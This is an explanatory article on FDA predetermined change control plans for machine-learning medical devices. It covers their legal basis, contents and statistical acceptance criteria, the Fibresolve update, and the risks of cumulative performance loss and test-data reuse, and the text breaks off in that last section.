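# Predetermined change control plans for machine-learning medical devices

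## Why updates to medical AI needed a new rule

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a document that a regulator authorizes together with a medical device. It sets out which changes the manufacturer will make later and how the manufacturer will test and release each one. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), introduced these plans for devices that use machine learning, meaning that their software relies on a model fitted to data rather than on rules written by a programmer. Some of these devices check mammograms for signs of cancer, and others screen for diabetic eye disease or monitor patients in intensive care. Manufacturers can often improve them by retraining the model on more data, but FDA's older rules required a new application for most retraining.

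### Three routes to market and one rule about changes

A device reaches the US market by one of three main routes, depending largely on its risk. The 510(k) is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request. If FDA grants the request, it can attach special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness using evidence about the device itself. FDA calls all three kinds of application marketing submissions. Some low-risk devices need none of them.

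FDA authorizes a device as it stood when the manufacturer applied. FDA's 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, restates the rules for later changes. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use (the general purpose for which FDA authorized the device). The threshold is lower for a PMA device, for which any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the original application, with some exceptions. The manufacturer can make changes below these thresholds without a new submission, but records them in its own files.

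FDA had already defined which software changes are significant enough to need review. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019, lists the main triggers: a new or altered risk of significant harm, a change to the safeguards against such harm, and a significant effect on clinical function or performance. The last trigger includes improvements, so the maker of a retrained model that finds many more tumors must apply for review, just as it would if the model had become much worse. FDA expected many changes to AI devices to involve retraining on new data or altering the model's architecture, and it expected such changes to need review.

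### Models that improve, decay and sometimes update themselves

Leaving a model unchanged is also risky, because its accuracy depends on how closely the cases it meets in use resemble its training data. Hospitals may buy scanners from another manufacturer, their patients may grow older, or a new treatment may alter who recovers. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) listed three risks for regulators to watch for: covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes; concept drift, where the same inputs come to mean something different for the patient; and instability, where small differences in the input produce large differences in the output. They did not measure these risks, so the article gives reason to expect accuracy to decline but no estimate of how fast.

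Gerke and colleagues also thought that the existing rule discouraged manufacturers from fixing the problem. An application costs money and takes effort. It also suggests that the version in use is deficient, which is awkward for the manufacturer if FDA refuses the update or takes a long time to decide. They thought companies would probably leave their models as they were.

At the time, FDA was dealing almost entirely with locked models. A locked model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and it does not change with use. The manufacturer can still retrain it, test the new version and release it, after which the device stays fixed until the next release. An adaptive model changes its behavior through a defined learning process after it has gone on sale, so the same scan could produce different results on different days. FDA divided that process into learning, in which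 the software works out a change from new data, and updating, in which the changed version goes into use.

In its 2024 guidance, FDA began to classify updates by whether a human takes part. Software makes automatic updates, which FDA also calls continuous learning, without a human step. Manual updates involve human input, review or decision at some point. Devices may be updated anywhere from once a year or less, in which case they are effectively locked, to continuously during use. The old rule was slow and expensive for locked models and nearly unworkable for models that update themselves, because applications could not keep up with the changes. Automatic updating has nonetheless stayed mostly a prospect. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the final guidance, described the AI devices on the market as locked.

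### The 2019 proposal

FDA published the discussion paper under docket FDA-2019-N-1185 to collect opinions, not as draft guidance. The agency warned that it might need new powers from Congress to fully implement the scheme. It had already accepted plans for later modifications in a few De Novo decisions on laboratory tests that use gene sequencing.

FDA proposed a two-part plan for software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. In the "SaMD pre-specifications," the manufacturer would describe how the model might change, which FDA called a "region of potential changes" around the original device. In the "algorithm change protocol," the manufacturer would set out the data and step-by-step procedures it would use to ensure that each change achieved its aim and the device stayed safe. FDA would review both parts with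 the device. The manufacturer could then make a change within those bounds and simply document it. If the manufacturer wanted to refine the plan for the same intended use, FDA might conduct a "focused review."

FDA sorted the changes themselves into three types, and noted that a single update could belong to more than one:

- **Performance.** The manufacturer retrains the model on more data of the same kind, for example to make it more sensitive to suspicious breast lesions in digital mammograms.
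- **Inputs.** The software accepts images from other makers' CT scanners, or a program that detects an irregular heartbeat from heart rate starts to use blood-oxygen readings as well.
- **Intended use.** An aid to diagnosis becomes a definitive diagnosis, a tool for adults extends to children, or a detector for one cancer extends to another.

The last type was the boldest part of the proposal. FDA judged it with a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national device regulators agree on common, non-binding documents. The grid sorts software into four risk categories by how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. A plan might allow the output to carry more weight for the same condition, if the protocol required enough evidence. It could not turn software that tracks the healing of scars into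 software that diagnoses melanoma. Under the present, tighter rule, changes must stay within the intended use, and FDA now considers most changes to the indications for use (the specific conditions and patients) too hard to assess in advance.

Besides the plan, FDA's 2019 scheme relied on the manufacturer's quality system, monitoring in real use, and periodic reports to FDA about the updates made. It drew on FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program, a pilot in which the agency would assess a company's culture of quality as well as its products. FDA had received more than one hundred comments when the docket closed on June 3, 2019, according to JD Supra (2019). Support varied, and many commenters urged FDA to clarify its expectations and align with standards that industry was already writing.

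### The objection that a device is only part of a system

Gerke and colleagues welcomed FDA's attention to adaptive models but thought the agency was wrong to review only the product. A patient's outcome also depends on the staff who feed the device data, the doctor who reads its output, the hospital's workflow and the insurer who pays. They expected AI devices to show a larger gap between test results and results in practice than drugs or ordinary devices do, because software depends so heavily on the organization around it.

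Gerke and colleagues' best evidence came from an older technology, computer-aided detection for mammograms. In the early 2000s, the US government's health insurance programs encouraged its use by paying extra for it. A later study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that doctors using it performed no better than before, and in some respects worse. Gerke and colleagues attributed this to how the doctors interacted with the software.

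Gerke and colleagues then turned to an example from FDA's 2019 paper, software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient is about to become unstable. Suppose the manufacturer retrains it, and the new version has the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms but gives its warning 15 minutes earlier. Although this looks like an improvement, nurses who hear an alarm and then see nothing wrong for 15 minutes may come to distrust it and respond less. This is a thought experiment, with no data on real nurses, but it identifies a kind of failure that testing the model alone, for example on recorded signals, would miss. Gerke and colleagues wrote that a regulator could approve an update by retesting the model on a reference set of patients if no human were involved, but that when humans are involved, the regulator has to ask how the update changes what they do.

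Following this argument fully would require FDA to authorize a device separately for each hospital, with named and trained users, and to revisit the decision as staffing or insurance changed. Gerke and colleagues considered this unachievable because expertise, resources and political support were lacking, and possibly undesirable because it might limit innovation. They proposed smaller steps: fuller studies of how clinicians react to the device's outputs, mandatory user training, continued monitoring, statistics on how people use the device, and clinical trials in the settings where it will be used.

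FDA cited the article in its 2024 guidance as one of the responses to its discussion paper, and adopted some of the smaller steps the article proposed. Test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, which addresses the worry that a model works only where it was developed. Manufacturers should also plan, where appropriate, to train users when an update arrives. For each device, the manufacturer still proposes whether to test on stored cases alone or to involve users, and FDA's reviewers decide whether that study design is adequate.

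*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes a scenario from the guidance in which the maker of a patient monitor may retrain it under a plan to reduce false alarms but may not add a new predictive claim. An update that promised earlier warning would probably go back to FDA for review, though that would not oblige anyone to test it on a ward. The larger part of the objection stands, because FDA still authorizes a device and its plan but does not review the insurer's payment rules or the hospital's staffing.

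### Good Machine Learning Practice

A sound plan depends on the manufacturer building and testing its models well, and in 2019 there was no agreed definition of good practice. FDA outlined one in its discussion paper, under the name Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP). It included relevant data, collected consistently; separate data for training, tuning and testing; and clarity for users. In October 2021, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency developed this outline into ten guiding principles.

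Principle 10 is the most relevant to updates. Under it, manufacturers should be able to monitor deployed models to maintain or improve their safety and performance. When they retrain a model after release, they should control the risks of overfitting (the model fits quirks of its new data and does worse on other patients), unintended bias, and degradation as the data drift. Principle 7 comes close to Gerke and colleagues' position because it emphasizes how well the human and the AI perform together rather than the model's performance alone.

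The IMDRF adopted a revised set of ten principles in January 2025 as document N88, which extended them beyond the three original regulators. The principles set no thresholds for acceptable drift and no schedule for monitoring, so each manufacturer must decide in its own plan how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### From discussion paper to statute and guidance

In its January 2021 action plan for AI software, FDA committed to developing the 2019 framework further. The question of legal authority remained open until December 29, 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can make a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement without submitting either, if the change is consistent with a plan that FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may set requirements for labeling, for performance, and for notification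 if the device does not function as intended under the plan. The section covers all devices, with or without software. It does not mention De Novo requests, for which FDA relies on the Act's existing De Novo provision.

FDA published a draft guidance for machine-learning devices on April 3, 2023, joint principles with Canada and the UK that October, and the final guidance on December 4, 2024. The guidance is FDA's non-binding account of how a manufacturer can satisfy Section 515C, which is law. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, FDA staff stressed that the plans are optional and that a company can still file a new submission for each significant change.

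FDA kept its policy substantially the same between the draft and final guidance, and mostly responded to requests for clarification. It widened the title and scope from machine learning to AI in general, although most of the plans it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices. It also explained what it meant by training, tuning and test data, because many engineers cause confusion by saying "validation" for what FDA calls tuning. RAPS (2024), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, highlighted a new section on tracking versions of a plan. FDA's notice in the Federal Register also lists clarifications on labeling, public summaries and surveillance after release.

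A few of the edits were substantive. Baumhardt (2025) compared the two texts in *Small Change* and found that manufacturers must now consider unintended bias as well as harm when they assess a plan's risks. FDA also now recommends plans for post-market surveillance instead of "real-world monitoring", which Baumhardt took to suggest a more formal approach. FDA relaxed its position on failed tests, too. Only an "unresolvable" failure now blocks an update, so a manufacturer that finds and fixes the cause can test again. That is reasonable when a test fails for an unrelated reason, but it largely leaves manufacturers to judge what counts as resolved.

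FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, apparently without changing its substance. Brown and Szewczyk's summary of the new edition describes the same three-part plan, limits and six worked scenarios as the December text, with the decision flowchart on the same page. FDA's web page for the edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the old docket number and lists no revisions.

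The agency has since turned to questions that the plans do not settle. It asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how people interact with them. Comments were due by December 1, 2025, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with questions about risk assessment and monitoring after release (FDA, 2026).

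## What a plan contains and which changes it can cover

A predetermined change control plan has three parts. In the Description of Modifications, the manufacturer lists each change it intends to make. In the Modification Protocol, it explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and in the Impact Assessment it weighs the benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan as a separate section of the marketing submission and cites its title and version number in the letter that authorizes the device. If the manufacturer does not resolve faults in the plan, FDA may still authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

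FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies when it reissued the guidance in August 2025, according to the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). The December 2024 text took its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on which patient characteristics to consider when collecting data.

### Describing the changes

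For each change, the manufacturer gives its reasons and specifies the characteristics and performance the device will have afterwards. FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. A general promise to keep improving the model would be too vague to assess. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspect images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it detects) from one stated percentage to another, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

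The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether the updates will be automatic or manual, and global or local. A global update goes to every device on the market. A local update adapts the device to a particular hospital or patient, and the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify it. In FDA's example of a local update, the device is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer has too little data at first on patients with a particular condition, so it later retrains the model for them and releases the new version only at the relevant sites. Updates that are both automatic and local are likely to be the hardest to supervise, because each hospital could end up with its own version that no person has examined.

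### The four components of the protocol

Most changes need new data, so the protocol begins with data management. The manufacturer describes where the data will come from, which patients the data will cover, and how it will establish the correct answer for each case, which FDA calls the reference standard. If clinicians supply that answer, the plan should give their number and qualifications and say how they will settle disagreements. The manufacturer must also keep its test data away from model development. FDA asks specifically about reusing test data, because developers who repeatedly see results on the same cases can tune the model to those cases without improving it for new patients.

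The retraining component identifies which parts of the software may change, from input processing to model architecture. It also specifies what triggers retraining, such as a date, a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift in the data.

For performance evaluation, the manufacturer sets in advance the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are the results a changed device must reach before release. It should show that a gain on one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss on another. For example, a model might find more tumors but raise many more false alarms. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparison with the original shows whether small losses have added up. A model that loses two percentage points of sensitivity in each of three updates ends up six points worse than the one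 FDA reviewed.

The last component, update procedures, covers how a new version reaches users and what happens afterwards. FDA asks whether users can decline an update, how the manufacturer will check that alarms and other safety functions still work, and how it will monitor performance and adverse events. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and whether it will rerun old patient data through the new model and tell people if their results change in a clinically meaningful way. Not all of these questions apply to every device.

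FDA suggests using a table to connect each planned change to its methods. Its sample covers three changes, with letters standing for methods that the manufacturer describes elsewhere in the submission:

| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method A | Method D | Method G | Method J |
| 2 | Method A | Method E | Method H | Method J |
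| 3 | Method B | Method F | Method I | Method J |

Here all three changes reach users in the same way, and two share a method for managing data, but each has its own test. If a cell under performance evaluation were empty, a reviewer would see immediately that the manufacturer had proposed a change without a way to test it.

### The Impact Assessment

FDA asks the manufacturer to do five things in the Impact Assessment:

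1. Compare the device with each change made on its own to the device with no changes.
2. Discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including the risks of harm and unintended bias.
3. Explain how the tests in the protocol will continue to ensure that the device is safe and effective.
4. Discuss how making one change affects another.
5. Describe the cumulative effect of making all the changes.

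Testing each change separately can miss problems that arise when changes are combined. The feeding-tube software might perform well after retraining, and the original model might perform well on a new X-ray machine, but the retrained model might perform badly on that machine. The assessment also covers how a change affects the rest of the device. In another of FDA's examples, an AI model adjusts an ultrasound system's settings during a scan, so changing the model can affect how the hardware behaves.

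### Which changes are suitable

FDA still considers two kinds of change from its 2019 proposal suitable: improving performance by retraining on the same kind of data, and changing the device's inputs or compatibility. A plan might add the patient's age as an input, for example, or support a new operating system. The proposal also allowed some changes to the intended use. In their place, FDA now accepts only certain changes to the device's use and performance, such as supporting use in a subgroup of the original patient population once the manufacturer has enough data about that subgroup.

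Each change should aim to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. By law, a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA generally does not allow changes to the indications for use through a plan, but it might make exceptions, for example to let the manufacturer name an additional device that works with the product. FDA weighs the risks of both the device and the change, so it may accept a change for one device and refuse it for another.

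FDA's examples show how closely a change must match the plan. In one, the plan lets the manufacturer of software for analyzing skin lesions extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet minimum specifications. The manufacturer can add two such phones without a new submission, but it needs one to use a thermographic camera or to offer a version directly to patients. In another, the manufacturer of the feeding-tube software retrains it on the same images to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but it still needs a new submission because the plan did not list it.

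Even an improvement for patients already covered by the indications can fall outside a plan. The maker of a shoulder-ultrasound device needs a new submission to claim that its retrained model performs better in a subset of children. The ventilator manufacturer can improve its software for a subgroup without one because its plan included that change.

### A worked example: the intensive-care alarm

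In FDA's patient-monitor example, the software reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient has become unstable. When the manufacturer retrains it under the plan, the acceptance criteria require the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The margin is the largest loss of performance that still counts as no worse. FDA leaves the values blank, so all the numbers below are invented.

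Suppose the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer runs the original and retrained models on the same 1,000 recorded episodes of instability, each from a different patient and none used in development. The original model detects 900 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Because another 1,000 episodes would give a slightly different result, the manufacturer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's sensitivity minus the original's. This interval is a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. The retrained model passes only if the whole interval lies above −3 percentage points.

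The calculation uses the episodes on which the models disagree. If, out of *n* episodes, the retrained model alone detects *b* and the original alone detects *c*, the difference in sensitivity is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Its standard error is approximately √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

| Retrained model | Episodes tested | Detected only by retrained model | Detected only by original | Difference in sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Inside the margin? |
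|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 25 | 30 | −0.5 points | −2.0 to +1.0 | Yes |
| Model B | 1,000 | 25 | 45 | −2.0 points | −3.6 to −0.4 | No |
| Model A, smaller test | 200 | 5 | 6 | −0.5 points | −3.7 to +2.7 | No |

Model A has a sensitivity of 89.5% and passes. Model B, at 88%, is also less than three points below the original, but it fails because the data are compatible with a loss of 3.6 points. Model A would also fail if the manufacturer had only 200 episodes for the test. This could seriously hinder local updates, since a single hospital may not have enough cases to show that its own version is no worse than the original.

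Model A must also reduce false alarms. Suppose the manufacturer tests both models on hour-long recordings from 2,000 stable patients. The original raises a false alarm in 400 recordings. Model A avoids 140 of these but raises 60 new ones, leaving 320. The rate falls from 20% to 16%, a reduction of 4 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 5.4). The interval excludes zero, so the reduction is statistically significant. The manufacturer can release model A under the plan, updating the labeling and telling users about the change.

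In a second version of the example, a retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before but can also predict instability before it begins. Claiming this ability requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The recorded episodes show whether the alarm sounds once a patient is unstable. To test predictions, the manufacturer would also have to decide how early a warning can come and how to score a warning when staff treat the patient and no instability follows. Even without the claim, the plan would not cover this update, because the false-alarm rate has not fallen.

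### Changes that nobody can foresee

The main objection to the plans' scope is that they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) raise this in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* while assessing an EU proposal to adopt PCCPs. They think anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Their examples are diagnostic models that learn continuously from new data and agentic systems (AI that can take actions on its own to carry out tasks) that consult databases such as PubMed, whose contents keep changing. They also note that in the US, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

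Freyer and colleagues still consider the plans a positive development. Their article is an expert interpretation by researchers, a lawyer and an employee of the device maker Philips, and it does not measure how many useful updates the plans have prevented.

The objection is weaker for continuous learning on a fixed task. A plan has to specify the task, the limits and the tests, but not what the model will learn. The maker of the intensive-care alarm does not know which patterns retraining will pick up. FDA has said it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates. In principle, the alarm could retrain itself every week if software tested each new version and blocked any that failed.

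A continuously learning device would need a steady supply of new test cases, often labeled by clinicians, and these would be hard to provide. Model A needed 1,000 episodes with reliable labels, and results on those episodes would become less informative if the software kept using them to select versions. FDA has not shown how it would handle this, and none of its six worked examples describes an automatic update.

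The safety case is stronger for excluding changes that nobody has described. To authorize a plan, FDA must find that the device meets the legal standard with each planned change included, which it cannot do for an unknown change. A plan broad enough to permit any added function would leave FDA with little to review. The collapsed-lung detector, for example, is as accurate as the feeding-tube function, but missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube, and FDA has not considered whether the same accuracy is good enough.

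Freyer and colleagues are therefore right about the limit, but that does not mean the plans should be broader. They recommend that EU authorities define the evidence, monitoring and triggers for reassessment that apply to software changes outside a plan. That seems a better approach to open-ended learning. An agent that consults PubMed is harder to fit into either system, because its answers can change even when the manufacturer has changed nothing. FDA's guidance on the plans does not discuss this case.

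### Generative AI and changes to underlying models

Generative AI, which produces new content such as text, makes devices harder to test and changes harder to control. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is not guidance. The discussion paper's 26 questions include some on files about underlying models and some on agentic systems, but PCCPs do not have their own category of questions. MedTech Dive reported after the discussion paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the questions are still mostly about future products.

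In a paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, FDA acknowledged that traditional testing on a representative sample may be impractical because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large". This is a problem for PCCPs too, because a manufacturer relies on repeating such tests after each change, and passing a test that cannot establish the first version's safety is weak evidence that the next version is safe.

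FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's article *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked FDA to evaluate performance on specific clinical tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care, instead of a device's general "competency". The Chamber was discussing evaluation, not PCCPs, but the approach could also help with updates. A manufacturer could set acceptance criteria for each task and repeat the tests whenever the model changed, though it would still need some way to look for failures outside those tasks.

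A manufacturer may build its device on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model. The other company can change that model for reasons unrelated to the device, and the manufacturer cannot plan for changes it does not know about. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten, FDA's paper raises the possibility that monitoring will need to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model.

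FDA has also proposed letting developers of foundation models voluntarily give it confidential information in a "device master file". In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule maker telling FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing the information would not authorize the model for use in any device, and that the device's maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A master file might help FDA understand a model, but it would not replace testing the device when that model changes.

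A manufacturer could make such a change fit a PCCP by using a fixed version of the foundation model until its device had passed the planned tests on the new one. The manufacturer would then control when the change took effect. This would work only if the model's developer kept the old version available for long enough and the tests could detect the failures that matter.

Hospitals may also want to change models themselves. Mosaic Clinical Technologies has petitioned FDA about vision-language models, which process images and text together. According to The FDA Group, the company asked whether such a model needs clearance or approval if its seller expects institutions to fine-tune it on their own data, and whether it is a finished device or a component. FDA's guidance addresses changes that a manufacturer plans and tests under its own quality system, but it does not explain how a plan would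 work if each hospital retrained the model.

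## What happens when a manufacturer updates a model under its plan

Once FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer decides whether each new version of the model falls within it. FDA does not see the test results before release. In its guidance, FDA expects the manufacturer to work through these steps:

1. Check that the Description of Modifications lists the change. If it does not, FDA's ordinary rules for device changes apply, and a significant change needs a new submission.
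2. Check that the retraining and testing followed the Modification Protocol. If they did not, the change will probably need a new submission, because a plan covers only changes that would otherwise have needed one.
3. Compare the results with the acceptance criteria. If the new version meets them, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labeling and releases it. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. It can repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan.

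In one version of FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for the patients named in its plan but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the change. The rule is sensible because a new way of deciding which answers are correct could raise a model's measured accuracy without improving the model.

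The new labeling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should leave out planned changes that the manufacturer has not yet released, since describing them would mislead users.

FDA considers it a deviation if a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell across state lines. FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking an injunction. Skipping a planned change is not a deviation, nor is filing a new submission instead of using the plan.

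Because FDA does not check each update, it relies heavily on the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures and records a company uses to control its products. FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the company's manufacturing methods or facilities break the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance only if the violation is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

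### Changing the plan and comparing a competitor's device

A manufacturer that wants to change the plan itself will usually need FDA's authorization. For example, if it widened a non-inferiority margin from three points to six, FDA's original finding would no longer cover the updates the plan allowed. The manufacturer has to submit the revised plan, and FDA recommends marking the differences from the old one. FDA then concentrates on those differences. It also needs a summary of the updates already made, but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

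When a competitor files a 510(k) and names an updated device as its predicate, section 515C requires FDA to compare the competitor's device with the predicate as it stood before any changes made under the predicate's plan. Suppose FDA cleared a tumor detector with a sensitivity of 90%, and its maker has since raised this to 94% under a plan. FDA would compare the competitor's device with the 90% version. It would also use that version if the updates had lowered sensitivity to 87%, so the competitor could not use the lower figure as its benchmark.

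The rule ties the comparison to evidence that FDA has reviewed, but a competitor's device may be compared with a version that nobody uses any more. The updated version can become a predicate only after its maker has included it in a later 510(k) and FDA has cleared it. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the predicates for devices authorized in 2024 had a median age of 2.2 years. A manufacturer could release several updates in that time.

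### The Fibresolve update

IMVARIA, a California company, makes Fibresolve, which analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. FDA authorized Fibresolve with a change control plan in 2024 through a De Novo request. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared that version with the update IMVARIA developed under the plan. They describe themselves as Fibresolve's developers and list IMVARIA among their affiliations.

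Version 1 uses a neural network that receives only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a vision transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part. The new network also receives the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after breathing in fully. Version 2 combines the results of both networks. If any of the extra information is missing, the device uses version 1 instead.

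Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centers, of whom 83 had the disease. Specialists from several disciplines had agreed on each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of patients. The plan set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the device correctly classifies as negative).

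| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie entirely above −10. Both also include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

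The ten-point margin was generous. Version 1 detected 41% of cases, so a loss of ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it had been finding. Version 2 would have passed even with a two-point margin, but the ten-point margin would still apply to a later update with a less favorable result.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their validation was not independent, because they reused the patients from the study that supported version 1's authorization. Some of their subgroups were small. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, so the extra information did not help detect the mild disease that is hardest to see. Twenty-nine patients had no recorded lung capacity and went through the version 1 fallback, so their results provide no evidence about the new network. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018,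 and the study has no data on how version 2 performed after release.

The paper describes a real example of a company testing an update against criteria set in advance. It argues that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. This is plausible, but the paper does not report how much time or money the plan saved.

### Small losses that add up

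Losses too small to fail any single test can add up over a series of updates. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each of five updates makes it four points worse than the version before. If the plan allows a loss of five points from the previous version, and the tests measure sensitivity perfectly, every update passes and the model ends at 70%. If the plan instead allows a loss of five points from the original version, sensitivity can't fall below 85%, so the first update passes at 86% and the second fails at 82%.

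Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug has to be no worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for models that sort patients into two groups. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one improved. They then compared several policies for approving updates.

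In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped places from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times and averaged the results:

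| Each update is tested against | Final sensitivity, steadily worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing only against the latest version allowed a loss of seven points when the proposed updates kept getting worse. Testing only against the original prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation. Once a model has become much better than the original, the manufacturer can release an update that is worse than the current version but still beats the original.

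The policy in the last row did well in both simulations. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 rounds, which made it slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the policy that tested only against the latest version.

Feng and colleagues designed their safeguards for a patient population that stays the same. When they let conditions change so that the better model at one time was the worse one at another, average sensitivity was lower under the strict policy (68.7%) than with no updates (71.2%). A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), took up this problem. The limitation is serious because drift is one of the main reasons to retrain a medical model. Feng and colleagues suggested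 that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

FDA's recommended comparison with both the original and the latest version would stop the fall from 90% to 70%, because the second update would fail against the original. It protects improvements less well. If both comparisons allow a drop of up to five points, a model could rise from 90% to 95%, then fall to 91% and then to 87%, and pass every time. Comparing each update with the best earlier version as well would block the drop to 87%. FDA leaves the acceptance criteria to each plan, so a manufacturer could add this test.

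### Reusing the same test cases

Good test cases are expensive, so manufacturers have reason to use them more than once. When they do, a developer who sees only whether an update passed or failed can still tune the model to those cases, by making more of the kinds of changes that passed.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) measured how bad this could get in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six authors worked at FDA, which also funded the study. The team measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

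In a simulated worst case, the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and kept pursuing those that passed. With no correction for repeated testing, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one worse model approved. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 in the tests, but on average it had actually fallen by 0.025. A real developer would rarely set out to exploit the test set like this, so the 75% shows what could happen under the procedure and is not a forecast.

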